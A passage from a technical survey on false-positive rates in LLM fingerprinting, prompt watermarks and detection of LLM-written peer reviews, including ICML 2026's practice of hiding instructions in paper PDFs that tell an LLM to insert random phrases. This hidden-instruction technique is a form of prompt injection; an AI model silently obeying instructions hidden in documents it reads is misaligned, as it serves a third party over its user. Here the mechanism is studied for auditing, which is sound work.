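A threshold is valid only for conditions like those of the controls. In PromptCOS, the controls for one programming model scored at most 0.06. A threshold just above that would have flagged most of the innocent prompts in the Gemma 2 test on question answering. The two tests also used different marks, so the model may not be the only cause, but a threshold set for one mark and model cannot be used for another without new controls.

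The right threshold also depends on the suspect model's settings. A threshold set on short replies is too low for long ones, which match by chance more often. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, can determine whether false positives are possible at all. In PROMPRINT, only random sampling could produce them.

Changing the number of queries can invalidate a threshold. When Hu and colleagues sent each LLMPrint prompt 200 times instead of 100, the false positive rate for Llama 3 8B rose from zero to 9.3%. They attribute this to a greater chance of accidental agreement, but do not say whether they recalculated the threshold for 200 queries. Either they kept the old threshold and it no longer suited the new procedure, or they recalculated it and the 13 control models were a poor guide to other models.

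Sometimes the verifier's own equipment changes the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the same watermark detector read different bits from the same images on x86 and ARM processors, because the two converted colours differently. Text detection doesn't involve colour conversion, but a different tokenizer or software library version could change a score in a similar way.

Verifiers should therefore run new controls whenever the model version, decoding settings, length cap or software changes. When a commercial model may have changed without notice, they can run a small batch of new controls as a partial check. If the true false positive rate is 1%, four or more of 100 controls will reach the threshold less than 2% of the time, so that result is a good reason to recalibrate. A lower count doesn't prove that the threshold still works, because even if the rate has risen to 3%, fewer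 than four of 100 controls will reach it about two times in three.

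## Combining several queries and testing many suspects

In most fingerprint schemes, the verifier sends several queries and accuses the suspect if enough replies match. False positives can be much rarer or much more common than with a single query, depending on how many matches the verifier requires. Similar arithmetic applies when a verifier repeats one query, checks many suspects or compares one output with many marks.

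### How many hits to require

Suppose an innocent system gives the expected response (a hit) to each of M queries with probability p, and that the hits are independent. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, like the letter matches in a window. The chance that an innocent system reaches the required number is:

| Hits required | 8 queries, 1% each | 10 queries, 10% each | 5 queries, 2.2% each |
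|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 65% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 26% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 7.0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.16% | under 0.001% |

Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to answer eight garbled queries with the same secret word. When Gloaguen and colleagues evaluated it, they counted a model as marked if at least one of the eight replies matched exactly. Under this rule, an unmarked model with a 1% chance of a hit on each query has a 7.7% chance of being falsely accused. Requiring two hits would lower this to 0.27% but miss more stolen copies. If further training has left a stolen model with a 30% chance of a hit on each query, requiring two hits instead of one reduces the chance of recognising it from 94% to 74%.

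The real chance per query is probably well below 1%, since the secret word in the printed example is Japanese for "hedgehog". Gloaguen and colleagues detected nothing in 15 runs on three unmarked models, a total of 120 replies. But if the chance were 1% per reply, 120 replies would contain no hit about 30% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a 1% rate.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 24,576 query-response pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To choose a response, the owner skips the most likely next tokens, which together hold 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The response is a sensible but uncommon continuation of an ordinary English sentence. The verifier sends M of these queries and requires m matching responses.

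Most of the unmarked models that Nasery and colleagues checked gave the secret response with a probability well below 10% on most fingerprints. Even at 10%, an unmarked model would produce five or more hits in ten queries only 0.16% of the time. Accepting a single hit would be useless at that rate, because 65% of unmarked models would produce at least one.

They also derive a limit that does not require measuring p. If the owner draws each response from k candidates and keeps the draws secret, an innocent model can match at most 1/k of them on average, whatever it tends to write. For m above M/k, this gives

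false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

The limit is weak for small sets. With three candidates and five hits out of ten, it is 57%. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same formula to calculate a cut-off for 1,024 pairs and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which comes to 401 matches. Fewer than 30 matches would be enough if innocent models gave the secret response only 1.4% of the time, its average probability under the original Llama model.

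The high cut-off protects innocent developers but can miss stolen models. Gloaguen and colleagues further trained three marked models on three public datasets, using two training methods. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the verifier never detected the fingerprint. The cut-off may not be the only reason, because Gloaguen and colleagues also required the whole reply to match, whereas Nasery and colleagues mostly used one-token responses.

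For PROMPRINT, the average chance of a hit under another system prompt is at most 2.2%. If the chance were 2.2% for every innocent application and the hits were independent, about one in 10,000 innocent applications would produce three or more hits on five pairs of query and expected token.

### When queries fail together

We can't safely assume either condition. Suppose 2% of innocent applications produce a hit on every query, and the rest produce a hit on 0.2% of queries. The average hit rate is still 2.2% per query, but the verifier will falsely accuse about 2% of innocent developers, 200 times as many as the binomial formula predicts. Adding more queries of the same kind won't reduce that 2%, because the same applications will produce hits on those queries too.

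Queries made by the same method often share a feature that can cause false positives on several of them at once. All eight queries in Instructional Fingerprinting share one secret word, so a model with some reason to write that word may do so repeatedly. Likewise, if a PromptCOS owner made five queries for the mark "educaçãoscrap", a Portuguese tutoring application could score 0.62 on all of them.

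The 2.2% in PROMPRINT is also only an average. For a typical query, the rate under the worst other prompt is 18.3%. If an innocent application had that rate for all five pairs, it would have a 4.6% chance of at least three hits, more than 400 times the chance calculated from the average.

Lee and colleagues tested several queries together, starting from pairs with a hit rate above 20% under some prompt other than the protected one. They added more pairs for the same protected prompt and tracked the average probability of a hit under that other prompt. This average fell sharply with the second pair and stayed below 10% from the fourth, so they recommend about five pairs.

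This is good evidence that most collisions depend on the particular query and not on the pair of prompts. If the same two prompts collided on every query, the average would have stayed above 20%. But part of the fall was inevitable, because the researchers had selected the first query for its high rate. Also, if four pairs average below 10% and one of them exceeds 20%, the other three could still average up to 6%, well above the general average of 2.2%. Finally, the experiment followed the prompt that was worst for the first query, but a different prompt might be worst for the five together.

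The verifier can treat the total number of hits across all the queries as a single score, which avoids assuming that the queries are independent. Each control system then contributes one score, and the usual methods for setting a threshold apply however the hits depend on each other. The verifier can also use the same data to check whether false hits tend to occur together. If the false positive rate is 2.2% per query and the queries are independent, only about one control in 200 should get two or more hits out of five. If five controls in 200 do, the binomial formula probably understates the false positive rate for the whole set.

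Nasery and colleagues tested sets of fingerprints on 14 unmarked models from different families, using several sampling methods, and on six marked ones. They concluded that ten fingerprints give a good trade-off between false positives and false negatives, but they present the results as curves and state no false positive rate. They could draw many sets from their 1,024 fingerprints, but they had only 14 unmarked models. Even if none of the 14 had ever reached the threshold, the true share of such models that do could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

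### Counting hits on multiple-choice answers

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reply to one of four letters. The owner takes a multiple-choice question, picks an answer that the model is unlikely to give, and optimises a string of added text to make the model give that answer. The verifier sends 20 of these questions with their added text and counts how often the suspect gives the chosen letter. A reply with no clear letter counts as a miss.

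With four options, chance hits are common. A model that guessed evenly would hit a quarter of the time:

| Protected model | Its own score | Derived models, average | Unrelated models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive (the protected model or one derived from it) scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The AUC was 0.944 for Llama 3 and 1.0 for the other three. An AUC does not give the false positive rate at any one threshold, and each figure was computed with only 8 to 11 unrelated models.

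The Llama 3 scores for unrelated and derived models are too close for a threshold on 20 questions to separate them well. If an unrelated model has an independent 29% chance of a hit on each question, the verifier must require at least 12 hits to keep the false positive rate below 1%. Derived models average only nine hits, so the verifier would miss most of them. More questions would help only if the hits are not strongly correlated.

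Wu and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprints built from the same model, template and dataset can be correlated. They suggest calculating with a smaller effective number of queries, or resampling whole groups of questions to estimate the error. If any two hits have a correlation of r, an average over M queries is only as precise as an average over M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 20 queries give the precision of about seven independent ones.

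Correlation could arise here if a model always answers "A" when the added text confuses it. If "A" is the chosen answer for 12 of the 20 questions, this model gets 12 hits without any connection to the owner's model, compared with only five if the chosen answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Wu and colleagues therefore vary the chosen letters as well as the questions. They also stop optimising the added text once the protected model changes its answer reliably enough, because the strongest texts tended to work on unrelated models too.

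A threshold may also fail to transfer to a commercial service. When Wu and colleagues queried an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B through OpenRouter, the protected model scored only 0.29, the same as the average unrelated model in the main test of the base version. It still scored higher than the three unrelated models tested with it, giving an AUC of 1.0, but a verifier using the 12-hit threshold would have missed it.

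### Retries, suspects and registered marks

If an application samples at random, a verifier who keeps repeating a query will eventually get a hit. If each reply has a 2.2% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is 36%. With a prompt whose rate is 18.3%, the chance is 87% after ten attempts. The verifier should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and record every reply, because keeping only the successful one makes a chance match look like strong evidence.

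Repeating a query is sometimes justified because a random sample can miss a real mark. Nasery and colleagues propose sampling several times when a high temperature hides their fingerprints. To reduce the number of queries needed, they also train the model on several acceptable responses to the same query. Both measures give an innocent model more chances to match. For example, accepting either of two responses can double the chance of a match.

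Checking many suspects also raises the chance of a false accusation. With a false positive rate of 1% per suspect, a verifier who checks 100 innocent applications has a 63% chance of accusing at least one of them, if the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false accusation in the batch is called the family-wise error rate. It matters to a platform that scans every application in its store, even if each test looks reliable.

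A verifier can also test a single output against many marks. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, studied statistical watermarks that give each user of a model a different key. To check a text, the detector calculates a score for every key and compares the highest with a threshold. This raises the same problem as taking the best of many windows in a reply. If each of K independent keys has a false positive rate of x, the chance of at least one false positive is

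1 − (1 − x)^K

This expression is never more than Kx, so it rises roughly in proportion to the number of keys and then levels off towards 1. Fu and Russell incorrectly describe the growth as exponential.

In their experiment, the false positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. These rates are high partly because the researchers tuned the thresholds on a development set instead of fixing a low false positive rate. With a fixed threshold and a 1% rate per key, 20 keys would give 18% and 2,000 would give almost 100%.

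Their solution uses some tokens for a signal shared by all users and the rest for the user's key. The detector first checks the shared signal, which requires only one comparison however many users there are. When a text had to pass both checks, the false positive rate showed no upward trend as keys were added, at 17.3% with 20 keys and 9.5% with 2,000. But fewer tokens remain to identify the user. With 2,000 keys, the share of texts with a fully correct result, including the user's identity, fell from 72% to 69%.

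The codebook scheme by Janas and colleagues involves far more comparisons, with about 16.8 million valid 127-bit sequences, or codewords. Even text written by a person has a nearest codeword, so the verifier needs a distance limit beyond which the result counts as no match.

Suppose the bits of an unmarked text behave like coin tosses, and the verifier accepts a codeword if the number of mismatched positions is within a limit. With a limit of 30, the chance that the text matches one particular codeword is about one in a billion, but the chance that it matches at least one in the whole codebook can reach 1.7%. Lowering the limit to 17, the number of errors this codebook can always correct, brings the chance for the whole codebook below one in ten billion, but it also rejects more damaged marks. These estimates may not hold for real text, because repeated phrases can make its bits less random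 than coin tosses.

### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by making each test stricter. To keep the rate for N comparisons at most α, the verifier limits each comparison's false positive rate to α/N. For 100 suspects and a family-wise limit of 5%, the limit is 0.05% per suspect. The correction works even if the errors are dependent, because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

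N must include every comparison that could have led to an accusation. If the verifier compares five replies from each of 100 suspects with 20 marks, and any match counts, there are 10,000 comparisons, and each can have a false positive rate of at most 0.0005%. If the verifier combines the five replies into one score, N falls to 2,000.

Testing more suspects makes the verifier miss more copies if it mustn't raise the overall chance of a false positive. Suppose PROMPRINT uses five pairs, each of which independently hits 2.2% of the time under other prompts. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the verifier must require two hits for one suspect, but three if it tests 100. A true copy running on the Llama model hits 74.4% of the time on each pair, so requiring the third hit lowers the chance of recognising it from 98% to 89%.

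For PromptCOS, a higher threshold costs little. Under the model of pure chance for a 14-character mark and 1,000 windows, going from one suspect to 100 raises the required score from 7/14 to 9/14, or from 0.50 to 0.64. Marked prompts average close to 1.00, so few of them would fall below the new threshold. The harder part is showing that real innocent applications exceed it as rarely as the correction demands:

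| Number of suspects | Limit per suspect | Controls to meet it on average | Controls to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

The number of controls needed grows in proportion to the number of suspects. With 99 controls, the p-value can't go below 0.01, which is too high when testing 100 suspects, so no score would justify an accusation.

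Testing many suspects can require much less extra evidence if the scheme's own randomness determines the chance of a match. Nasery and colleagues describe a scheme in which the owner gives each customer a copy of the model with a different random selection of fingerprints. When a leaked copy appears, the owner counts how many of its fingerprints each customer's copy contains and names the customer with the highest count. If each fingerprint goes into half of the copies, an innocent customer's copy contains all F fingerprints found in the leaked one with probability 1/2^F. To keep the risk of a false match below 0.5%, the owner needs eight fingerprints for one innocent customer and 19 for 2,048 innocent customers. Some customer will always have the highest count, even if the leaked model is not one of the marked copies, so the owner should first require enough hits to show that it is.

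The correction can also be stricter than necessary. If 100 suspects run on the same base model and tend to produce false positives together, the family-wise error rate may be close to the rate for a single suspect. In that case, dividing the significance threshold by 100 loses true detections for little benefit. Rao and colleagues designed a separate test for whole batches of peer reviews.

Another way to save queries is to screen all suspects with a lenient rule and retest only those that match. The second round should use a different mark as well as new queries, because an application that matched the first mark for an ordinary reason, such as a common word, is likely to match it again.

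## Drawing the mark at random to bound the error rate

Control runs measure how often the innocent systems in the sample match the mark, but the next suspect may be unlike any of them. An owner can avoid this problem by drawing the mark at random from a fixed list, with every entry equally likely. If a text was produced without knowledge of the draw, the chance that it matches is the share of the list's entries it contains, which the verifier can count.

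Nasery and colleagues used the same idea to limit the false positive rate of their model fingerprints. Rao and colleagues used it to build a complete test for peer reviews, and the machine learning conference ICML used a version of it in 2026 to reject hundreds of papers.

### The test for a single review

A conference could instead choose a phrase that few past reviewers have used and flag every review that contains it. Rao and colleagues reject this approach because a phrase that is rare overall may still be a favorite of one reviewer, who would be flagged repeatedly. Habits also change, partly because people pick up expressions from LLM-written text, so old reviews are poor controls for new ones.

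Their own test works as follows:

1. Before reviewing starts, the organisers draw one mark from the list and hide an instruction in the paper's PDF that tells an LLM to use it.
2. When a review arrives, they check whether it contains the drawn mark. If it doesn't, they do not flag it.
3. They count how many different marks from the whole list the review contains. If there are more than k, they do not flag it.
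4. Otherwise, they flag the review.

If the list has W marks, the false positive rate is at most k/W. The proof treats as fixed the text of any review by a person who has not seen the hidden instruction. Suppose the text contains v marks from the list. If v is greater than k, step 3 clears the review. Otherwise, the organisers flag the review only if they drew one of those v marks, which has probability v/W, and this is at most k/W. The bound holds for every possible text, so it also holds for any mixture of reviewers and writing styles.

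For example, with a list of 1,000 technical terms and a limit of k = 10 listed terms per review, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The limit protects people whose reviews contain unusually many of these terms. Without it, a review that mentioned 300 of the 1,000 terms would have a 30% chance of containing the drawn term, even if the average reviewer's risk were tiny.

If the mark has to appear in a fixed position, such as the opening words, a review can contain only one of the listed marks there. The bound is then 1/W, and the organisers don't need step 3.

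### Testing a whole batch

A conference tests tens of thousands of reviews and wants to avoid even one false accusation. The Bonferroni correction would give each review an equal share of the permitted error, so the largest permitted count for a batch of R reviews would be

k = α × W/R

where α is the limit on the family-wise error rate. The longest list that Rao and colleagues tried contains invented citations, each made up of a surname and a year. It combines 9,999 common surnames with the 11 years from 2014 to 2024, which gives 109,989 marks. With 10,000 reviews and a limit of 1%, k is 0.01 × 109,989/10,000, or 0.11. A review that contains its own mark has a count of at least 1, so the test can never flag anything. The conference would need a list of a million marks to raise k to 1.

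The Holm-Bonferroni method, a less strict variant, fails for the same reason. It flags nothing unless at least one p-value is 0.000001 or less, and the smallest p-value a review can have is 1/109,989, or about 0.000009. Rao and colleagues write that the Bonferroni correction could still hold the family-wise error rate to 0.32 for their two shorter lists, but this does not follow from their formula. With 1,200 marks and 10,000 reviews, k stays below 1 even if α is 100%.

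Equal shares waste most of the permitted error, because a review that contains no listed marks cannot be flagged by mistake and needs no share at all. The batch test therefore adds up the actual risks. Each time a review contains a listed mark, there is a 1/W chance that it is the mark drawn for that review. If the reviews contain S such occurrences in total, the chance of at least one false accusation is at most S/W. The organisers can flag every review that contains its drawn mark as long as

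S ≤ α × W

For the citations, a 1% limit allows 1,099 occurrences in the whole batch, however many reviews there are.

If S is too high, the organisers discard reviews or marks until it meets the limit. If they discard a review, nobody can flag it. Discarding a mark from the list usually reduces detection much less, because only about one review in W will have been assigned that mark. The best marks to discard are those that occur in many reviews, such as a citation that happens to match a real and popular paper. A simple algorithm repeatedly compares the worst remaining review with the worst remaining mark and discards whichever reduces S more relative to the detection lost.

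The organisers must finish counting and discarding before they see which marks they drew. If they knew the draws, they could keep the reviews they suspected and discard others, and the bound would no longer hold.

### Control runs on ICLR reviews

Rao and colleagues checked their tests on reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, which had not hidden any of their marks in its papers. They used 10,022 reviews from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and 28,028 from 2024. The three lists occur in ordinary reviews at very different rates:

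| | Invented citation | Opening phrase | Technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the list | 109,989 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2021 reviews with at least one listed mark | 2.6% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| 2024 reviews with at least one listed mark | 1.9% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Average number of listed marks per review, 2021 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 4.6 |
| Average number of listed marks per review, 2024 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 4.7 |
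| Reviews that contain a randomly drawn mark | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

A verifier who flagged every review that began with any of the 1,200 opening phrases would have falsely accused about 120 reviewers from 2021. If the verifier instead draws one phrase at random for each paper and looks only for that phrase, the expected number of false accusations falls to 120/1,200, or 0.1.

The technical terms were a poor choice because almost every review contained several of them, even though Rao and colleagues took the 1,000 keywords that authors had attached to the fewest ICLR 2024 submissions. Words that authors seldom choose as keywords may still be common in their sentences. With an average of 4.6 listed terms per review, the draw should match about 0.46% of innocent reviews. The observed rate was 0.48% when k was 50, well below the guaranteed maximum of 5%, because few reviews contain close to 50 terms.

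To measure detection, the researchers added 100 LLM-written reviews that contained their marks. With k = 50, the single-review test flagged all 100 of those with technical terms. With k = 10, it flagged 83, because the other 17 contained more than ten listed terms. With k = 1, it flagged none. The test for citations and opening phrases flagged all 100 marked reviews and no others.

The batch test produced no false accusations, but its ability to detect LLM-written reviews depended heavily on the length of the list:

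| Mark | Limit on the family-wise error rate | Occurrences allowed in the batch | Marked reviews found, 2021 | Marked reviews found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 1% | 1,099 | 100% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 0.1% | 109 | 92% | 92% |
| Opening phrase | 5% | 60 | 44% | 24% |
| Opening phrase | 1% | 12 | 6% | 4% |
| Technical term | 5% | 50 | 4% | 1% |
| Technical term | 1% | 10 | 0% | 0% |

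The marked reviews also use up part of the limit, because the organisers cannot tell them from innocent ones while counting. For the opening phrases in 2021, about 120 occurrences came from people and 100 from the added reviews. To cut the total from 220 to the 60 allowed at a 5% limit, the algorithm discarded three common phrases and 80 reviews, which removed many of the marked reviews.

The batch test can therefore never flag more than α × W reviews. An organiser who expects 500 violations and wants a family-wise error rate of 1% needs at least 50,000 marks, and more if innocent reviews also contain some of them.

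The absence of false accusations is weak evidence for the bound. For the citations, the 2021 reviews contained about 320 listed marks, so the expected number of false accusations in the whole batch was 320/109,989, or about 0.003. Even if the true rate were 100 times the bound, there would probably have been no false accusations. Confidence in the bound has to come from the proof. The control runs mainly show that the code works and which lists are too common to be useful.

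### The ICML 2026 deployment

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and had two policies on using LLMs in reviewing. Policy A banned their use, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. The organisers, Agarwal and colleagues, assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either was acceptable. They took action only against reviewers under Policy A. Under Policy B, a mark could have come from a permitted use.

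For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and put them in the hidden instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The consequences were severe:

- They deleted all 795 reviews.
- They removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged, and deleted the rest of those reviewers' work.
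- They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML requires a qualified author of a submission to serve as its "reciprocal reviewer", and 398 of the flagged reviewers had this role. Their co-authors lost the paper too.

The first version of the announcement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. The organisers later corrected this, explaining that 108 of them were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission.

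Agarwal and colleagues state that the probability of drawing a given pair of phrases is below one in ten billion. This is correct, as 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion pairs. However, the false positive rate for a review depends on how many of those pairs it contains. A review with ten listed phrases contains 45 pairs, so its chance of matching by accident is about one in 320 million. The chance of at least one false match across the whole conference is higher still because there were so many reviews.

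In an update on 26 March, the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, or one in 10,000. They did not show the calculation, but the result is plausible. A probability of 0.0001 allows for about 1.4 million pairs of listed phrases across all Policy A reviews. If 795 reviews are 1% of the total, there were about 80,000 reviews. If half of those fell under Policy A, each could contain nine listed phrases, which form 36 pairs, and the probability would still be about 0.0001.

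The figure also suggests that the organisers required both phrases. If one had been enough, a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 would allow fewer than ten occurrences of listed phrases across all the Policy A reviews, and the flagged reviews alone contain far more. With single phrases, the batch test could have flagged at most 17 reviews at that limit. Requiring a pair makes the list 85,000 times longer without adding new phrases.

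Several reviews of one paper share the same draw, so their errors are not independent. The bound still holds because it adds each review's probability of error rather than multiplying them.

The 0.0001 bound covers only reviews that contain the mark by coincidence. The proof assumes that the reviewer knew nothing about the draw, so the bound does not apply to someone who quotes the hidden text to complain about it. The organisers relied on a manual check of every flagged review to handle such cases. That check can only remove accusations, so it cannot raise the error rate.

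The marks also had an advantage over general detectors of AI-written text, which the organisers did not use. Policy A allowed incidental use of LLMs in tools such as spelling and grammar checkers. A grammar checker can make a review look machine-written, but it never reads the submitted PDF, so it can't produce the two phrases. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews in which the detectors often classified human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written. At this scale, even a 1% false positive rate would mean hundreds of wrongful accusations.

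The organisers missed many violations in return for this protection. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of responding Policy A reviewers admitted using an LLM. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% of reviews flagged, because it counts reviewers, covers only people who chose to respond and includes uses that would leave no trace in the review. But the gap is large, and Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted in its answer. The method had been public for almost the whole review period, so a careful violator could have found and removed the phrases.

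### Decoy marks and the rank test

The test for reviews needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a text contains each listed mark. A rank test works with any score. The owner draws a set of K marks, picks one of them at random to embed and never uses the rest. The unused marks are decoys. The verifier later scores all K marks on the same suspect and makes an accusation only if the real one is among the k highest. Then

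false positive rate ≤ k/K

An innocent system may give the K marks any scores, but only k of them can rank in the top k, so the real mark, drawn at random from the K, lands there with probability at most k/K. Ties must count against the owner, meaning that the real mark ranks below any decoy with the same score. With 99 decoys and k = 1, an innocent system has at most a 1% chance of being accused.

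The formula resembles the rank-based p-value from control runs, but the verifier compares the real mark with decoy marks on the same suspect instead of comparing the suspect with other systems. The verifier therefore doesn't have to find innocent systems that resemble the suspect. To test 100 suspects with a family-wise error rate of 5%, the verifier needs 1,999 decoys instead of 1,999 control applications.

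*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* applies this test to documents marked with invisible characters. Each mark has eight groups of four characters from an alphabet of 121. The first five groups are the cue, and the last three are the reply. A trusted party issues the set of K marks and records which one the owner embeds, so the owner cannot look at the scores and then claim the highest-scoring mark.

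During the audit, the verifier inserts each mark's cue into passages from the protected documents and has the suspect model continue them. A mark's score is the number of continuations that contain its matching reply. The decoy cues must go into the same passages as the real one, since a model may react to the passage as well as to the cue. The real mark must also score above zero, so a model that never produces any of the replies is always cleared.

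The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral. The researchers trained them further on blog posts, poems or news articles, usually 1,000 documents of which 40 carried the mark. They tested five real marks for each of the six combinations of model and text type and compared them with 99 decoys. The real mark came first in 29 of 30 cases (96.7%). The exception was a mark in news articles that the Mistral model never reproduced. Another mark, in poems, scored an average of only 0.37 over three repetitions of the test, so a single repetition would probably have missed it.

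No decoy produced its reply in more than 100,000 queries, so the observed false positive rate was 0%. With 99 decoys, the guaranteed bound is still 1%, and only more decoys can lower it. Adding decoys in this scheme is easy because nobody has to embed them or train a model on them, though each one requires another round of queries. The 1% bound looks very cautious, since the results show that a string of 12 particular invisible characters hardly ever appears by accident.

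### When the draw does not protect the suspect

The rank test relies on a proof by Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that most existing methods for showing that a model trained on a particular text cannot establish their false positive rate. Their proof requires that the owner draw the real item uniformly from the set of alternatives, and that the suspect model be independent of the draw unless it used the item.

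Without a random draw, an owner can badly underestimate the error rate. Suppose an innocent model has a 50% chance of reacting strongly to one particular text, for unknown reasons, and never reacts to any other. An owner who tests that text will make a false accusation half the time, but an error rate estimated from other texts the model has not seen will be zero. If the owner instead draws the text at random from K texts, they will seldom get that one, and the overall error rate stays within k/K.

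The guarantee therefore applies to the procedure including the draw, and an owner who draws a bad mark keeps using it. If "educaçãoscrap" were one of 100 equally likely marks, the owner would have a 1% chance of drawing it, but could then wrongly accuse one Portuguese tutoring application after another. ICML limits this damage by drawing new phrases for every paper. An owner with a single marked prompt cannot do that, so a second mark for confirming positive results is still useful.

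The first condition rules out comparisons with alternatives that the owner did not draw. For example, a publisher could not compare a model's familiarity with a published article to its familiarity with earlier drafts. The final version is usually more polished and complete, and that alone may make it more predictable to the model.

The second condition can fail even after a fair draw. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that was not trained on the books will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because their publication led to encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites that repeat the name in the rest of the training data. Invisible characters are less likely to have this effect, since few people will notice or quote them. A visible mark could lose its protection against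 false positives if someone discussed it online and an innocent system learned it from that discussion.

### Why the bound does not cover PromptCOS

PromptCOS fails both conditions. Its optimiser chooses the mark because it is easy to elicit, so there is no list of equally likely alternatives. The suspect's reply is also not independent of the mark, because even an innocent application receives the verification query, which the optimiser has tuned to produce the mark.

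Adding random strings as decoys afterwards would not help. In the PromptCOS version without auxiliary tokens, unmarked prompts averaged a watermark similarity of 0.93, apparently because the query alone could elicit the mark. No query has been tuned to elicit the random strings, so they would score far lower on the same replies. The real mark would almost always score highest, and the verifier would take this as strong evidence against innocent developers.

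Approximate matching is a smaller obstacle. In the test for reviews, the verifier can count every listed mark that reaches the threshold, including partial matches. This weakens the bound because one text can now match several marks, as with the 80% rule for opening phrases. The rank test needs no adjustment if the verifier scores every mark by the same rule.

A randomised version of PromptCOS would have to give the decoys the same advantages as the real mark. The owner could proceed as follows:

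1. Run the whole optimisation K times on the original prompt with the same settings, to make K packages. Each consists of a marked prompt, a verification query and a signal mark.
2. Check the quality of all the packages and replace any that perform badly.
3. Draw one package at random, deploy its prompt and keep the others secret and unused.
4. Send all K queries to each suspect under the same conditions, and score every reply against the mark from its own package.
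5. Make an accusation only if the drawn package scores higher than every other and also reaches the usual threshold.

An innocent system has had no contact with any of the packages, so the drawn package has at most a 1/K chance of ranking first. This holds even though the optimiser chose the marks, because it chose them all the same way. If it tends to pick strings that the query alone can elicit, the decoys will score highly too and the real mark will rarely stand out. The threshold in step 5 can only lower the false positive rate further.

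The method takes a lot of work, since a 1% bound requires 100 optimisations and at least 100 queries per suspect, and a 5% bound requires 20 optimisations and at least 20 queries. The test might also miss copies, because the K marked prompts share most of their wording and a stolen prompt could respond to some of the decoy queries as well as to its own. The owner can measure this before deployment by sending all the queries to the drawn prompt.

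A design that needs fewer queries would fix the query first and then draw the mark from a long list. Innocent replies to that query could not depend on the draw, and the verifier could score a single reply against every mark in the list without sending another query. Getting the prompt to produce the mark would be difficult, because the optimiser could adjust only the prompt, and Yang and colleagues already found it hard to embed marks that they had chosen in advance, such as trademarks. The owner would have to measure how many real copies such a mark still detects.

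## False claims by a dishonest owner

Control runs measure how often innocent systems match a mark that nobody fitted to them, so they give no information about a mark chosen because an innocent system already produces it. The "World picker" reply scores 0.43 against "WORLDalipicker", but a claimant who had read the reply first could have named "World picker" as the mark and scored 1.00. Clean control runs with "WORLDalipicker", however many, would not have protected that application's developer from such a claim.

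In a false claim, the accuser arranges the evidence so that an innocent system will fail the test. The accuser may study one system and fit the query and mark to it, or prepare a query and mark that work on many systems and wait for a target to appear. A reliable date on the evidence can expose the first kind of claim but not the second, because the accuser prepared that evidence before the target appeared.

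### Evidence prepared before the target exists

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the problem for image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. Earlier research had covered people who forge a mark for a model they can inspect. Liu and colleagues' accuser has a harder task because they must register dated evidence before the suspect model exists.

In most of the schemes they attacked, the evidence is a set of images with deliberately wrong labels. An honest owner trains a model to give those labels, so unrelated models should rarely do so. A dishonest accuser instead registers altered images that most models for the same task misread in the same way. The table shows how often models gave the registered labels:

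| Scheme and task | Honest evidence, highest score of an unrelated model | Honest evidence, lowest score of a copy | False claim, score of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi, small photographs | 10% | 48% | 94% |
| EWE, small photographs | 2% | 64% | 69% |
| Adi, faces | 26% | 59% | 68% |

The innocent model in the last row is Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service whose design and training data the researchers did not know. In all three rows, honest evidence separates copies from unrelated models well, but the false claim scores higher than some real copies.

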